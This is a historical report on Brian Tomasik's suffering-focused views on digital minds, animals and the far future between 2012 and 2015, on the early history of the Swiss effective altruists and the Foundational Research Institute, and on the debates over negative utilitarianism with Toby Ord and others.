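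Tomasik left Microsoft in 2013, the year the Foundational Research Institute began work, to concentrate on future suffering. In late October he wrote two essays, five days apart, on what people with his aims should do. According to his biographical page, he took one more job in the period, working briefly on machine learning in 2015 for FlyHomes, a real-estate startup.

### Why digital minds?

The first reason was the number of minds that could suffer in the future. In the 2015 essay, Tomasik again relied on Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ future minds. If only one in a trillion of them suffered, there would still be 10²⁶ sufferers, or ten million for each of the 10¹⁹ insects alive today.

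In 2012 he also believed that so few people were working on the suffering of digital creatures that just discussing it might have a large effect. As he read more, he found many papers on artificial suffering, although most concerned humanlike or animal-like machines and few mentioned simple subroutines. Since nobody would be running astronomical numbers of such programs soon, he came to expect that other people would take up the subject in time.

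The third reason was that values might last if they took hold early enough. A campaign for hens can help them within a few years, but concern for digital minds has to survive until those minds exist and for as long as people go on making them. If a change in attitudes has a 90 percent chance of surviving each century, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand. But if an AI takes permanent control after one century and keeps the values people hold at that time, the change only has to survive for that century.

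This is the least certain of the three reasons, because it depends on an AI that preserves its goals. Tomasik discounted work on the far future partly because evolution or random noise might instead cancel any effect people have now. He was also unsure whether he wanted values to last. He didn't want to commit the future to a morality that might look silly to people who understood the universe better, but he didn't want its values to drift at random either.

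### Changing people's values or changing the race

Tomasik's first strategy was values-spreading, and the animal movement was an obvious place to try it. In December 2012 he described concern for artificial minds as "antispeciesism at its broadest application". Activists who had asked people to care about fish and insects already had practice arguing for beings that don't look or act human.

He made the case to activists in a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, "Why Digital Sentience is Relevant to Animal Activists". He observed that activists usually look at the short-term, tangible results of their work, and argued that its spillover effects on the far future also matter as machine intelligence becomes increasingly dominant. On this view, a campaign for animals might also help digital minds, and its effect on attitudes might matter more than its effect on the animals.

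Other advocates took up this reasoning. *Why Animals Matter for Effective Altruism* treats the far future, including digital sentience, as the strongest reason for many people to prioritize animal advocacy. Sentience Politics published an article, since reposted by the Center for Reducing Suffering, that contrasts charities for beings alive now with charities for beings who will live later. Both suggest that the argument spread among animal advocates, but they don't show that anyone else changed careers because of it.

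The other strategy was to influence how people build AI. Tomasik set out a version of it on 23 October 2013 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. The term "differential intellectual progress" comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted risk-reducing research to advance faster than risk-increasing research. For AI, this means work on safety should outpace work on making systems more capable. Tomasik accepted the idea but would have replaced "risk" with "suffering".

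He argued that a team racing to build AI has to build something that can win, even if the result falls well short of what the team wants and ignores what everyone else wants. Such a team is unlikely to spend time on safeguards against cruel simulations or suffering subroutines. If the race slows down, the competitors have time to agree on how AI should behave, and suffering reducers can ask for such safeguards as part of the agreement. Everyone's values then have a better chance of being realized, which is why he called the project "positive-sum".

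Many of his proposals were unrelated to computers, including more philosophy and social science, more liberal-arts education and better institutions for international cooperation. He admitted that much of this sounded like a graduation speech. He guessed that direct work on AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of SIAI, did more good per dollar, though he doubted the difference was vast. He also applied the idea to small decisions. For example, it gave him a slight reason to encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy instead of electrical engineering.

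Tomasik recognized that if thoughtful people slow down while everyone else carries on, the thoughtful people lose the race. He considered what would happen if the United States slowed its technology and China did not. He thought Chinese control of the future might be slightly worse, partly because China showed less concern for animal welfare at the time, but he guessed that the overall speed of the world's technology mattered much more. That answer is more convincing for technology that crosses borders easily than for a race in which the first country to finish takes control.

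Tomasik was less sure about slowing economic growth. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, what matters is how much wisdom people gain before then. He imagined a medieval society that developed technology so fast that it was about to build general AI. Its beliefs and institutions would have improved too, but it would have missed centuries of learning about politics and ethics. But growth can also encourage trade and democracy, and a stagnant economy might lead to a war that speeds up military research. He left the question open, and thought changing the rate of growth was unlikely to be the best use of anyone's money either way.

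### Why he came back to MIRI

Tomasik supported MIRI even though he feared space colonization. In February 2015 he argued that preventing a plague or an asteroid strike makes colonization more likely, but that a rogue AI would probably colonize space itself. Stopping a rogue AI would therefore mostly change who does the colonizing, and he found it "reasonably likely" that work of this kind would reduce suffering on balance.

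That removes his original objection but makes only a weak positive case, since he has put the probability that human control of AI would cause less suffering at only 52 percent. He gave his other reason in October 2013. He wrote that, from a suffering-focused point of view, it would probably be better if humans never developed general AI, but that they would do so whether he liked it or not, so his best chance of making a difference was to push it in a more humane direction.

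### Seat belts and parking lots

Tomasik himself raised the strongest doubts about all this. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (Tomasik 2013), dated 28 October, begins with a conversation from 2005. A friend told him that utilitarianism couldn't work because every action has a million consequences. He replied that the unknown effects could equally be good or bad, so they cancel out, and a safer seat belt can be judged by the injuries it prevents.

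In the essay, his older self replies that people who survive car crashes go on to eat chickens and fish, so seat belts may be bad. But safer cars encourage driving, which leads to more parking lots, and insects that would have lived and died painfully on that land never exist, so seat belts may be good. More driving also worsens climate change, which may destabilize politics and make compromises about the far future harder to reach. Whether seat belts seem good or bad depends entirely on how far one traces their effects.

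Tomasik recommended looking for actions that seem good in a wide range of scenarios, such as promoting cooperation and philosophical reflection. He compared us to an altruist in 1800, who could not have guessed which issues would matter two centuries later but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would. Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, highlights the claim that people can't ignore "unknown unknowns" or assume they cancel out.

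But the seat-belt dialogue is also an argument against Tomasik's own recommendations. A more peaceful world might colonize space sooner, which he expected to increase suffering. Wiser people might decide to fill the galaxy with life. Tomasik replied to the second problem that wiser people might feel more sympathy for those who care mainly about suffering, and would at least see the advantages of compromise. By February 2015 he was more cautious, pointing out that if most people want to spread life and a few oppose it, research that makes both groups more effective can leave the few worse off.

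The essay also implies that the choice between animals and AI matters less than it might seem. In 2008 Tomasik had asked people at SIAI what "insanely important" projects they had. They described work in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science, none of which seemed even ten times better than what academics were doing, so he concluded that SIAI's work might not matter much. Five years later he concluded instead that the academics' work mattered more than he had realized, because it also helped later generations to think. Every charity affects the far future somehow, so he didn't expect any to be astronomically better than the rest. In a companion essay, reposted on the EA Forum, he suspected that many charities differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and that some do net harm.

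### Forty percent for the present

Tomasik returned to the question on 6 February 2015 with two charities. The Humane Slaughter Association tries to reduce the pain of slaughter for millions of animals, while the Foundational Research Institute studies how to reduce suffering in the far future. Suppose that a charity like the first helps a billion animals now, and that a charity like the second helps none but is 1 percent better at improving the far future. With 10³⁸ beings alive for 10¹⁰ years, there are 10⁴⁸ years of life to influence. Let *m* be the tiny fraction of this that a charity can really affect, after allowing for everything that could go wrong. The research charity does more good if

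0.01 × *m* × 10⁴⁸ > 10⁹,

which means that *m* only has to be greater than 10⁻³⁷.

The weak point is the assumption that the research charity is 1 percent better at improving the far future. If it were 1 percent worse, the slaughter charity would be better in both periods, however large the future was. A larger future increases the difference between the charities but doesn't help determine which one is better. Tomasik answered that a person's guesses only have to be right 50.0000000001 percent of the time. That is true, but nobody could ever check whether their guesses are that accurate. A later supplement to his essay, *Should altruists prioritize the far future?*, distinguishes how much of all expected suffering lies in the far future from how much of the difference that an action makes lies there.

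Tomasik also listed some less mathematical doubts. He would have enjoyed studying philosophy even with no wish to help anyone, so he had reason to be suspicious of the conclusion that it was also the best way to help. Many of the people who wanted to shape the far future were under 30, and he thought several vastly overestimated their own importance. He felt uneasy with the idea that writing abstract papers was the best response to a world full of suffering animals.

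The argument for working on AI because it was neglected had also weakened. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, possibly more than MIRI had received from all its donors in the previous decade. Tomasik still thought AI might be among the most important subjects for altruists, but much less urgent than before. He now considered only wild animals, insects and negative utilitarianism too far from the mainstream. By 2015, neglect was therefore partly a reason to move back from digital minds to animals, even if it had favored digital minds in 2012.

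He still thought a dispassionate calculation somewhat favored the far future. But images of people and animals in extreme agony had "defined" his purpose in life, and he needed to do something about such suffering directly. He decided to devote at least about 40 percent of his resources to the short term and the rest to the far future. He admitted that he used to call such splitting irrational, but now defended it by saying that he had two separate sets of goals.

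### If this is a simulation

He developed another argument for helping in the short term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. The essay dates from June 2016, just after the period this report covers, but he had the first ideas for it in 2013 and 2014. "Future fanaticism" is his name for the belief that short-term effects are negligible compared with far-future ones. He probably held this belief himself from about 2006 to 2013.

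The argument starts from Bostrom's suggestion that advanced civilizations may run many simulations of people like us. In a simplified version, suppose that the far future contains 10³⁰ times as much conscious life as the present century, and that one part in a million of it consists of simulated people who believe they live in this century. There are then 10²⁴ simulated copies of the century for each real one, and the chance that ours is real is about 10⁻²⁴. Most simulations probably end early, because a long one takes far more computing power, so work on the far future pays off only in the real century. Its expected advantage is

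10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁶,

or a million instead of 10³⁰. Helping someone today works in either case. If the future is 10⁴⁰ times as large, the number of simulated copies grows in proportion and the advantage is still a million. The far future's sheer size, which had made it seem to outweigh everything else, drops out of the calculation.

Influencing distant events is also much harder than helping someone now, which reduces the far future's advantage to less than a factor of a million, but Tomasik's rough estimate still favored the far future by several orders of magnitude. One later commenter thought that his guess of one part in a million was much too high, since an advanced civilization would have little reason to spend so much on simulating its past. If the share were one part in 10¹⁵, the advantage would rise to 10¹⁵. The same commenter objected that some simulations may be long-lived, and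 that these could dominate the calculation unless they are extremely unlikely. The argument does reduce the far future's advantage, but the size of the reduction depends on figures that nobody knows.

### A shift in work more than in causes

In 2013 Tomasik stopped earning money to fund other people's projects and began doing research himself, but his causes changed much less than his work did. His essay on wild animals had given top priority to the far future from the start, and his first large commitment as a donor was to an AI organization. He also kept working for animals after 2013, serving on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators until 2015 and publishing the journal version of the wild-animal essay that November.

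The current index of Tomasik's website lists about 80 items under "Animals" and 17 under "The future". These counts are only a rough guide, because the index includes work from after 2015 and he filed several essays on digital minds under "Consciousness". Many of the animal essays cover subjects as specific as worm composting and the zooplankton in wastewater, so he probably had not lost interest in animals.

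His support for animal charities narrowed, and by 2015 he felt comfortable supporting only two, the Humane Slaughter Association and Animal Ethics, which works on wild-animal suffering. He worried that other groups would encourage people to preserve wilderness, and he wasn't sure that vegetarianism reduced animal suffering overall. These doubts came from his views about nature and had little to do with AI.

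According to the Global Priorities Project's *On 'causes'*, one sign that two kinds of work belong to the same cause is that understanding one helps people understand the other. This was usually true of Tomasik's work on animals and on the far future. He compared learning programs with fruit flies and asked whether either could feel anything. In the simulation essay, his example of short-term work was replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects would live and suffer. His example of work for the far future was persuading people that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems, because of the wild animals in them.

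## Swiss and German effective altruists and the Foundational Research Institute, 2011–2015

An organization in Basel, Switzerland, also made Tomasik's combination of animal welfare and research on the far future its program. It had grown out of a movement best known for criticizing churches, and in 2015 it took the name Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

### From secular humanism to effective altruism

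The Giordano Bruno Foundation (Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, or gbs) promotes secular humanism in Germany and gained legal status in April 2004. Typical entries in its chronology of main events, *Chronologie der wichtigsten Ereignisse*, include a parade float of a papal dinosaur shown during the Catholic World Youth Day in Cologne in 2005 and a 2009 campaign to replace Ascension Day with a holiday for evolution.

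Animals were already part of the foundation's program. In 2011 it gave a €10,000 ethics prize to Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri, who had started the Great Ape Project, a campaign to give other great apes rights to life, liberty and bodily integrity. The German government's commissioner for disabled people tried and failed to stop the ceremony. Afterward the foundation relaunched the project in Germany with a brochure arguing that chimpanzees and bonobos belong in the genus *Homo*.

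GBS Switzerland was the foundation's chapter in Basel. Its best-documented leader is the philosopher Adriano Mannino, whom the Effective Altruism Foundation calls a co-founder and the main creative mind behind many of its activities. On the *Effective altruism* page of his website, Caviola also describes himself as a co-founder and former director. Lukas Gloor, who later helped introduce the term "s-risk", was working on the group's research by 2015.

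Singer's ideas about charity gave the humanists a second cause. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus* retells his example of a passerby who can save a drowning child by ruining a €500 suit. It argues that since most people would save the child, it would be irrational to keep money for luxuries when it could save a life elsewhere. The Swiss chapter spread this message mostly through talks. In 2014 its student group in Basel, "frei denken" ("thinking freely"), held 20 talks and meetups, and groups in Bern and St. Gallen together held another 20.

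The group's legal history is confusing because three organizations overlapped. A second Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland, became tax-deductible slightly before GBS Switzerland did, so it received some large early donations and hired some of the staff. The Foundational Research Institute's *FRI Financial Statement 2016* dates the charter of the Effective Altruism Foundation to 24 July 2015. GBS Switzerland transferred its activities and money to the new foundation that November, and the second association dissolved on 15 December. When the foundation writes that "we" started something in 2013 or 2014, it means these predecessors.

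### Canteen menus and poker winnings

The group's first large project was Sentience Politics, which tried to help animals through Swiss direct democracy. It collected support for local ballot initiatives that would put more vegetarian and vegan meals in public canteens. A canteen serves thousands of people, so one successful vote might spare more animals than persuading diners one at a time. The first votes took place after 2015. Voters in Basel rejected one initiative two to one, and voters in Zurich and Lucerne approved milder counterproposals.

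Sentience, as the organization is now called, gives its founding year as 2014, but the Effective Altruism Foundation says 2013. The group's accounts support the earlier date, at least for the start of the work, because they show that about a quarter of its 2013 spending went to the project.

The second project, Raising for Effective Giving (REG), asked professional poker players to donate part of their winnings. It launched at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas in the summer of 2014, and about 50 professionals soon joined. They were already familiar with expected value, since they made their living from bets that often lose but pay off on average. Tomasik had used the same expected-value reasoning in 2009 to defend giving to SIAI.

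The group also used REG to raise money for causes other than its own. The Effective Altruism Foundation later calculated that the project had raised over $14 million at a cost of a little over $500,000. More than $6 million went to fighting poverty, over $3.5 million to reducing risks from new technologies and over $3 million to helping animals.

### Toby Ord writes to his friends

Other effective altruists besides the Swiss group and Tomasik held suffering-focused views, and by early 2013 these views were common enough to worry Toby Ord in Oxford. He wrote his February essay against negative utilitarianism because he was surprised that some of his friends in the movement accepted it. He hoped to convince readers that the theory was "a bad thing to bet the future of our world on". He discussed one living advocate, Pearce, and didn't mention the Swiss.

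Ord also asked readers to imagine a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering. Something threatens to reduce its inhabitants to a life in which their only pleasures are potatoes and muzak, an image he borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone who cares only about suffering would have no reason to prevent this, since nobody suffers either way, and Ord thought the example needed no further argument.

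The example's point was not obvious to everyone. Mannino reported a few months later that Tomasik had found a strikingly similar claim convincing, namely that orgasm, meditative calm, "perfectly subjectively fine muzak" and the absence of consciousness are all equally good. Someone who believes this can deny that the utopians lose anything, provided they don't miss their old lives. Ord had called such a view of well-being crazy, so the example would persuade only readers who already thought joy was better than contentment.

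Ord also argued that if most human lives contain more bad than good, then, other things being equal, a murder would benefit the victim, and the best healthcare system would be the one that saved the fewest lives. Advocates of this view could point to the grief and fear that deaths cause, but they would still have to regard the death itself as good for the person who died. This is a serious problem for anyone who combines negative utilitarianism with that view of ordinary lives, but not for people who think most human lives are fine and worry about rarer, much worse suffering.

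Finally, Ord suggested that many people drawn to the theory really care about those who are worst off. He proposed testing this with a choice between sparing a very lucky person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person is not simply putting suffering first.

Knutsson wrote the most detailed early reply, though not until June 2016. He first objected to Ord's statement that no mainstream philosopher, as far as Ord knew, had supported negative utilitarianism. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist had placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family" in 1995, J. W. N. Watkins had called himself a sort of negative utilitarian, and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" in 2003. These examples refute Ord's claim as he made it, because his definition of negative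 utilitarianism included views that merely give suffering extra weight. They are weaker evidence of support for the strict version, in which only suffering counts.

Knutsson also answered the old objection that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world. He argued that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it would justify painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people replaced them, or violence that led to a sufficiently happy future. He is right that neither theory rules out mass killing in principle. But the classical version requires someone to create the replacements, whereas an empty world is enough for the strict negative version.

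Knutsson denied that there must be a precise point where one more pinprick makes an infinite difference. Extreme suffering might be vague in the way baldness is: some men are clearly bald and others clearly not, although no single hair makes the difference. Or the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all possible happiness together is worth at most a million units, it can outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of two million. A ceiling avoids Ord's sudden jump, but it also means that beyond some point, making billions more people happy would add almost no value.

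The two also disagreed about everyday choices. Ord thought that people who exercise or run for a bus to the theater accept some suffering in return for happiness. Knutsson replied that a healthy person at the gym probably isn't suffering, and that exercise prevents illness and bad sleep later. His reply explains most of Ord's examples, but not the hypothetical trade of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, which has no later benefits.

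In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), Vinding called Ord's essay influential and said it misrepresented both Popper and negative utilitarianism. A later blog post is titled *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*.

### An argument about the word "therefore"

Mannino set out his position in July 2013, in reply to *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, an introduction to the movement by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. Muehlhauser (2013) divided the movement's work into poverty, the far future, animals and "meta" work, such as research on which causes to support. He named Tomasik and Pearce as inspirations for the animal work but did not mention them under the far future, although both had been writing about it for years.

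The post *Four focus areas of effective altruism* said that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones and "therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the huge populations of the far future. Adriano Mannino objected to the "therefore" in a comment, arguing that one can care equally about everyone who will ever live without wanting to fill the universe with happy people. The comment is listed on the LessWrong page *All of Adriano_Mannino's Comments + Replies*.

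Mannino separated two claims that Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste combines: that future people matter as much as present people, and that it is morally urgent to bring happy people into existence. He thought the argument depended almost entirely on the second claim. Someone who accepts it will probably agree with Bostrom even if they care more about the present, while someone who accepts only the first may not. He complained that when he disagreed with Bostrom, people immediately assumed he cared less about future generations.

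His point holds if people discount the future by a fixed factor. Even if a future life counts for only a thousandth of a present one, Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century are still worth 10³⁵ present lives. But economists usually discount by a percentage each year. At just 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a present life, so a century with 10³⁸ lives would matter less than one person today. Mannino granted that Bostrom needed to reject very heavy discounting, but even a rate that sounds light defeats the argument. This gave Muehlhauser a good reason to keep the first claim in a text for newcomers, some of whom were economists, and he deleted only the word "therefore".

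Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation Muehlhauser had cited alongside Bostrom's article, didn't think Mannino needed to disagree with the sentence. He argued that nearly all possible suffering is in the far future too, so a negative utilitarian should also want above all to make the long-term future go well. Mannino replied that he fully agreed and thought this was obvious. Their agreement was limited, since "going well" could mean a galaxy full of happy people to Beckstead and one without misery to Mannino. Beckstead said his dissertation assumed, as he thought most people would, that human influence on the future would be good, and did not address speculative arguments that it would be bad.

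Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, asked why a huge population had to include miserable lives. He suggested that a superintelligent AI in sole control could guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. He added that colonization could produce astronomical benefits without any new people, by letting existing people live on after the Sun's energy ran out. Mannino answered that nobody could guarantee that such an AI would exist or be friendly, and linked to Tomasik's list of dystopian scenarios. He argued that a huge expansion would produce a huge number of tortured lives in expectation, even if they were not inevitable.

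Mannino then went further than Tomasik usually did. When asked how many happy lives it takes to make up for one miserable one, he took "the zero option very seriously", apparently meaning that no number would be enough. He reasoned that never being born would not have been a problem for him, but being born into misery would have been. Tomasik's pessimism depended on how terrible extreme suffering is, while Mannino's argument does not rely on an extreme exchange rate between happiness and suffering, because it implies that creating happy people does nothing to compensate for miserable lives.

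Shulman replied with Tomasik's own 2-to-50 estimate, and he and Mannino then argued about how close ordinary people's exchange rates come to Tomasik's. Pearce asked whether the camps could agree on a "cosmological policy consensus". He wrote that, as long as nobody created experiences below zero, negative utilitarians would accept widely different futures, including one in which probes filled the surrounding galaxies with hedonium. Pearce wondered whether his suggestion was too optimistic, but it resembles the compromise that Tomasik was about to write up.

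In other comments, Mannino connected animals to AI design by asking why an AI that acted on the considered wishes of "our" species should include only humans. He argued that the only non-arbitrary "we" is the community of all minds. Another member, with the username "see", replied that ethics has to start from what humans are like, and that humans can't value chickens as much as their own children. Mannino answered that if a type of agent turned out to be sadistic racists, nobody would conclude that those agents ought to practice sadistic racism.

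### The institute

On 11 July 2013, three days after Muehlhauser's post, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll to name an organization that would study future suffering. The winning name was Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Timelines records that FRI's domain dates from 30 August 2013 and that the Internet Archive first saved its website on 21 April 2014, though the site may have been online earlier.

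The Swiss group provided the organization behind the Foundational Research Institute. The Effective Altruism Foundation says in its list of projects that it founded the institute, while a 2015 hiring post in the *Working At EA Organizations series* calls the institute its "sister-organization". Legally, the institute was both a project of the foundation and a recognized club in Switzerland, and by 2016 the foundation managed all its money.

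Tomasik wrote most of the institute's well-known early essays, including those on compromise, suffering subroutines and AI takeover. He wrote the main essay on compromise before the institute had a domain name, so at first the institute mostly brought work he was already doing under its name. It also hosted older essays, including the web version of the essay on wild animals.

The blog Crucial Considerations followed, and its domain was registered on 30 November 2014. Timelines describes it as one of the institute's blogs, but the Effective Altruism Foundation lists it as a project of GBS Switzerland, which suggests that little separated the two organizations.

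The foundation's accounts show that the research was small compared with everything else. All figures are in Swiss francs. The 2014 figures show how the two associations allocated donations, and the 2015 figures are expenses.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | 494,935 | 728,067 |
| Movement building, outreach and operations | 110,894 | 131,413 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 |
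| Raising for Effective Giving | 47,812 | 75,166 |
| Research, including the institute | 29,204 | 72,261 |
| **Total** | **795,369** | **1,119,338** |

Much of the grant money only passed through Basel, because donors could choose an international charity and deduct the gift from their Swiss taxes. Excluding grants, research rose from about 10 percent of the budget in 2014 to 18 percent in 2015. In 2013, research can't have exceeded about 5 percent of total spending, since grants and Sentience Politics together accounted for about 95 percent.

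The accounts do not list staff numbers, but the 2015 hiring post describes a small team that was short of money. The team wanted to fill three positions, including one for a researcher at the institute who would work on AI, technological forecasting and anything else about the far future that might help reduce suffering. Applicants were to contact Tomasik or Gloor. Leaders often did the paperwork themselves because they had trouble finding reliable volunteers.

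The institute grew quickly after 2015. In 2016 the foundation gave it about 439,000 francs, half of the 878,000 that donors had left unrestricted. Only 14 percent of the 372,000 francs that donors had earmarked for particular projects went to the institute. The board considered donors' interests when dividing the unrestricted money, but the difference suggests that the foundation's leaders valued this research more than most of their supporters did.

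Timelines also links the institute to the first round of AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, announced on 1 July 2015, because one grantee was Kaj Sotala, "who is at FRI". The chronology dates from 2018, so the present tense doesn't show that Sotala worked there when he received the grant, or that the institute received any of the money. Sotala's paper with Gloor appeared in 2017, and his connection with the institute may have started after the grant.

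### Why there?

Suffering-focused views had more influence on the leaders in Basel than on those in Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area. Mannino defended them in public, and the foundation describes its aim as doing the most good "in terms of reducing suffering". Ord argued against them in Oxford, and Muehlhauser's introduction, written from the Bay Area, presented the far future mainly as a source of potential value. This evidence covers only a few prominent people, so little can be concluded from it about ordinary members. The Swiss foundation's charter, however, is neutral, since it refers to improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, a goal classical utilitarians could also accept.

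Secular humanism can't explain the contrast, because most of the Bay Area's rationalists were atheists too, though it may have made people in Basel more willing to question the special status of humans. The German parent foundation shared the atheism and the interest in apes, but on its page about effective altruism it recommends bed nets, deworming and campaigns against factory farming, and doesn't mention the far future.

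Animal politics is a better candidate. People who have spent years thinking about factory farms know how an industry can cause more suffering as it grows, and may find it easier to imagine space colonization doing the same. But Singer, who inspired much of this activism, is not a negative utilitarian, and many animal advocates elsewhere never became negative utilitarians either.

German-language philosophy is another possible influence. Metzinger had proposed his principle ten years before the institute began, but he joined the foundation's academic advisory board only in December 2018, and several of the other philosophers on Knutsson's list are Swedish, British or American.

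The simplest explanation is that a few persuasive people shaped each group's views early on. Most of the foundation's employees had begun as volunteers, and the team already knew most of the people who applied for jobs. Newcomers to a group that recruits this way are likely to learn about the far future from the founders and what they recommend, which in Basel included Tomasik's essays. The same process would have favored Ord's views in Oxford. Three groups are too few to test this, and nobody seems to have surveyed their members' views at the time.
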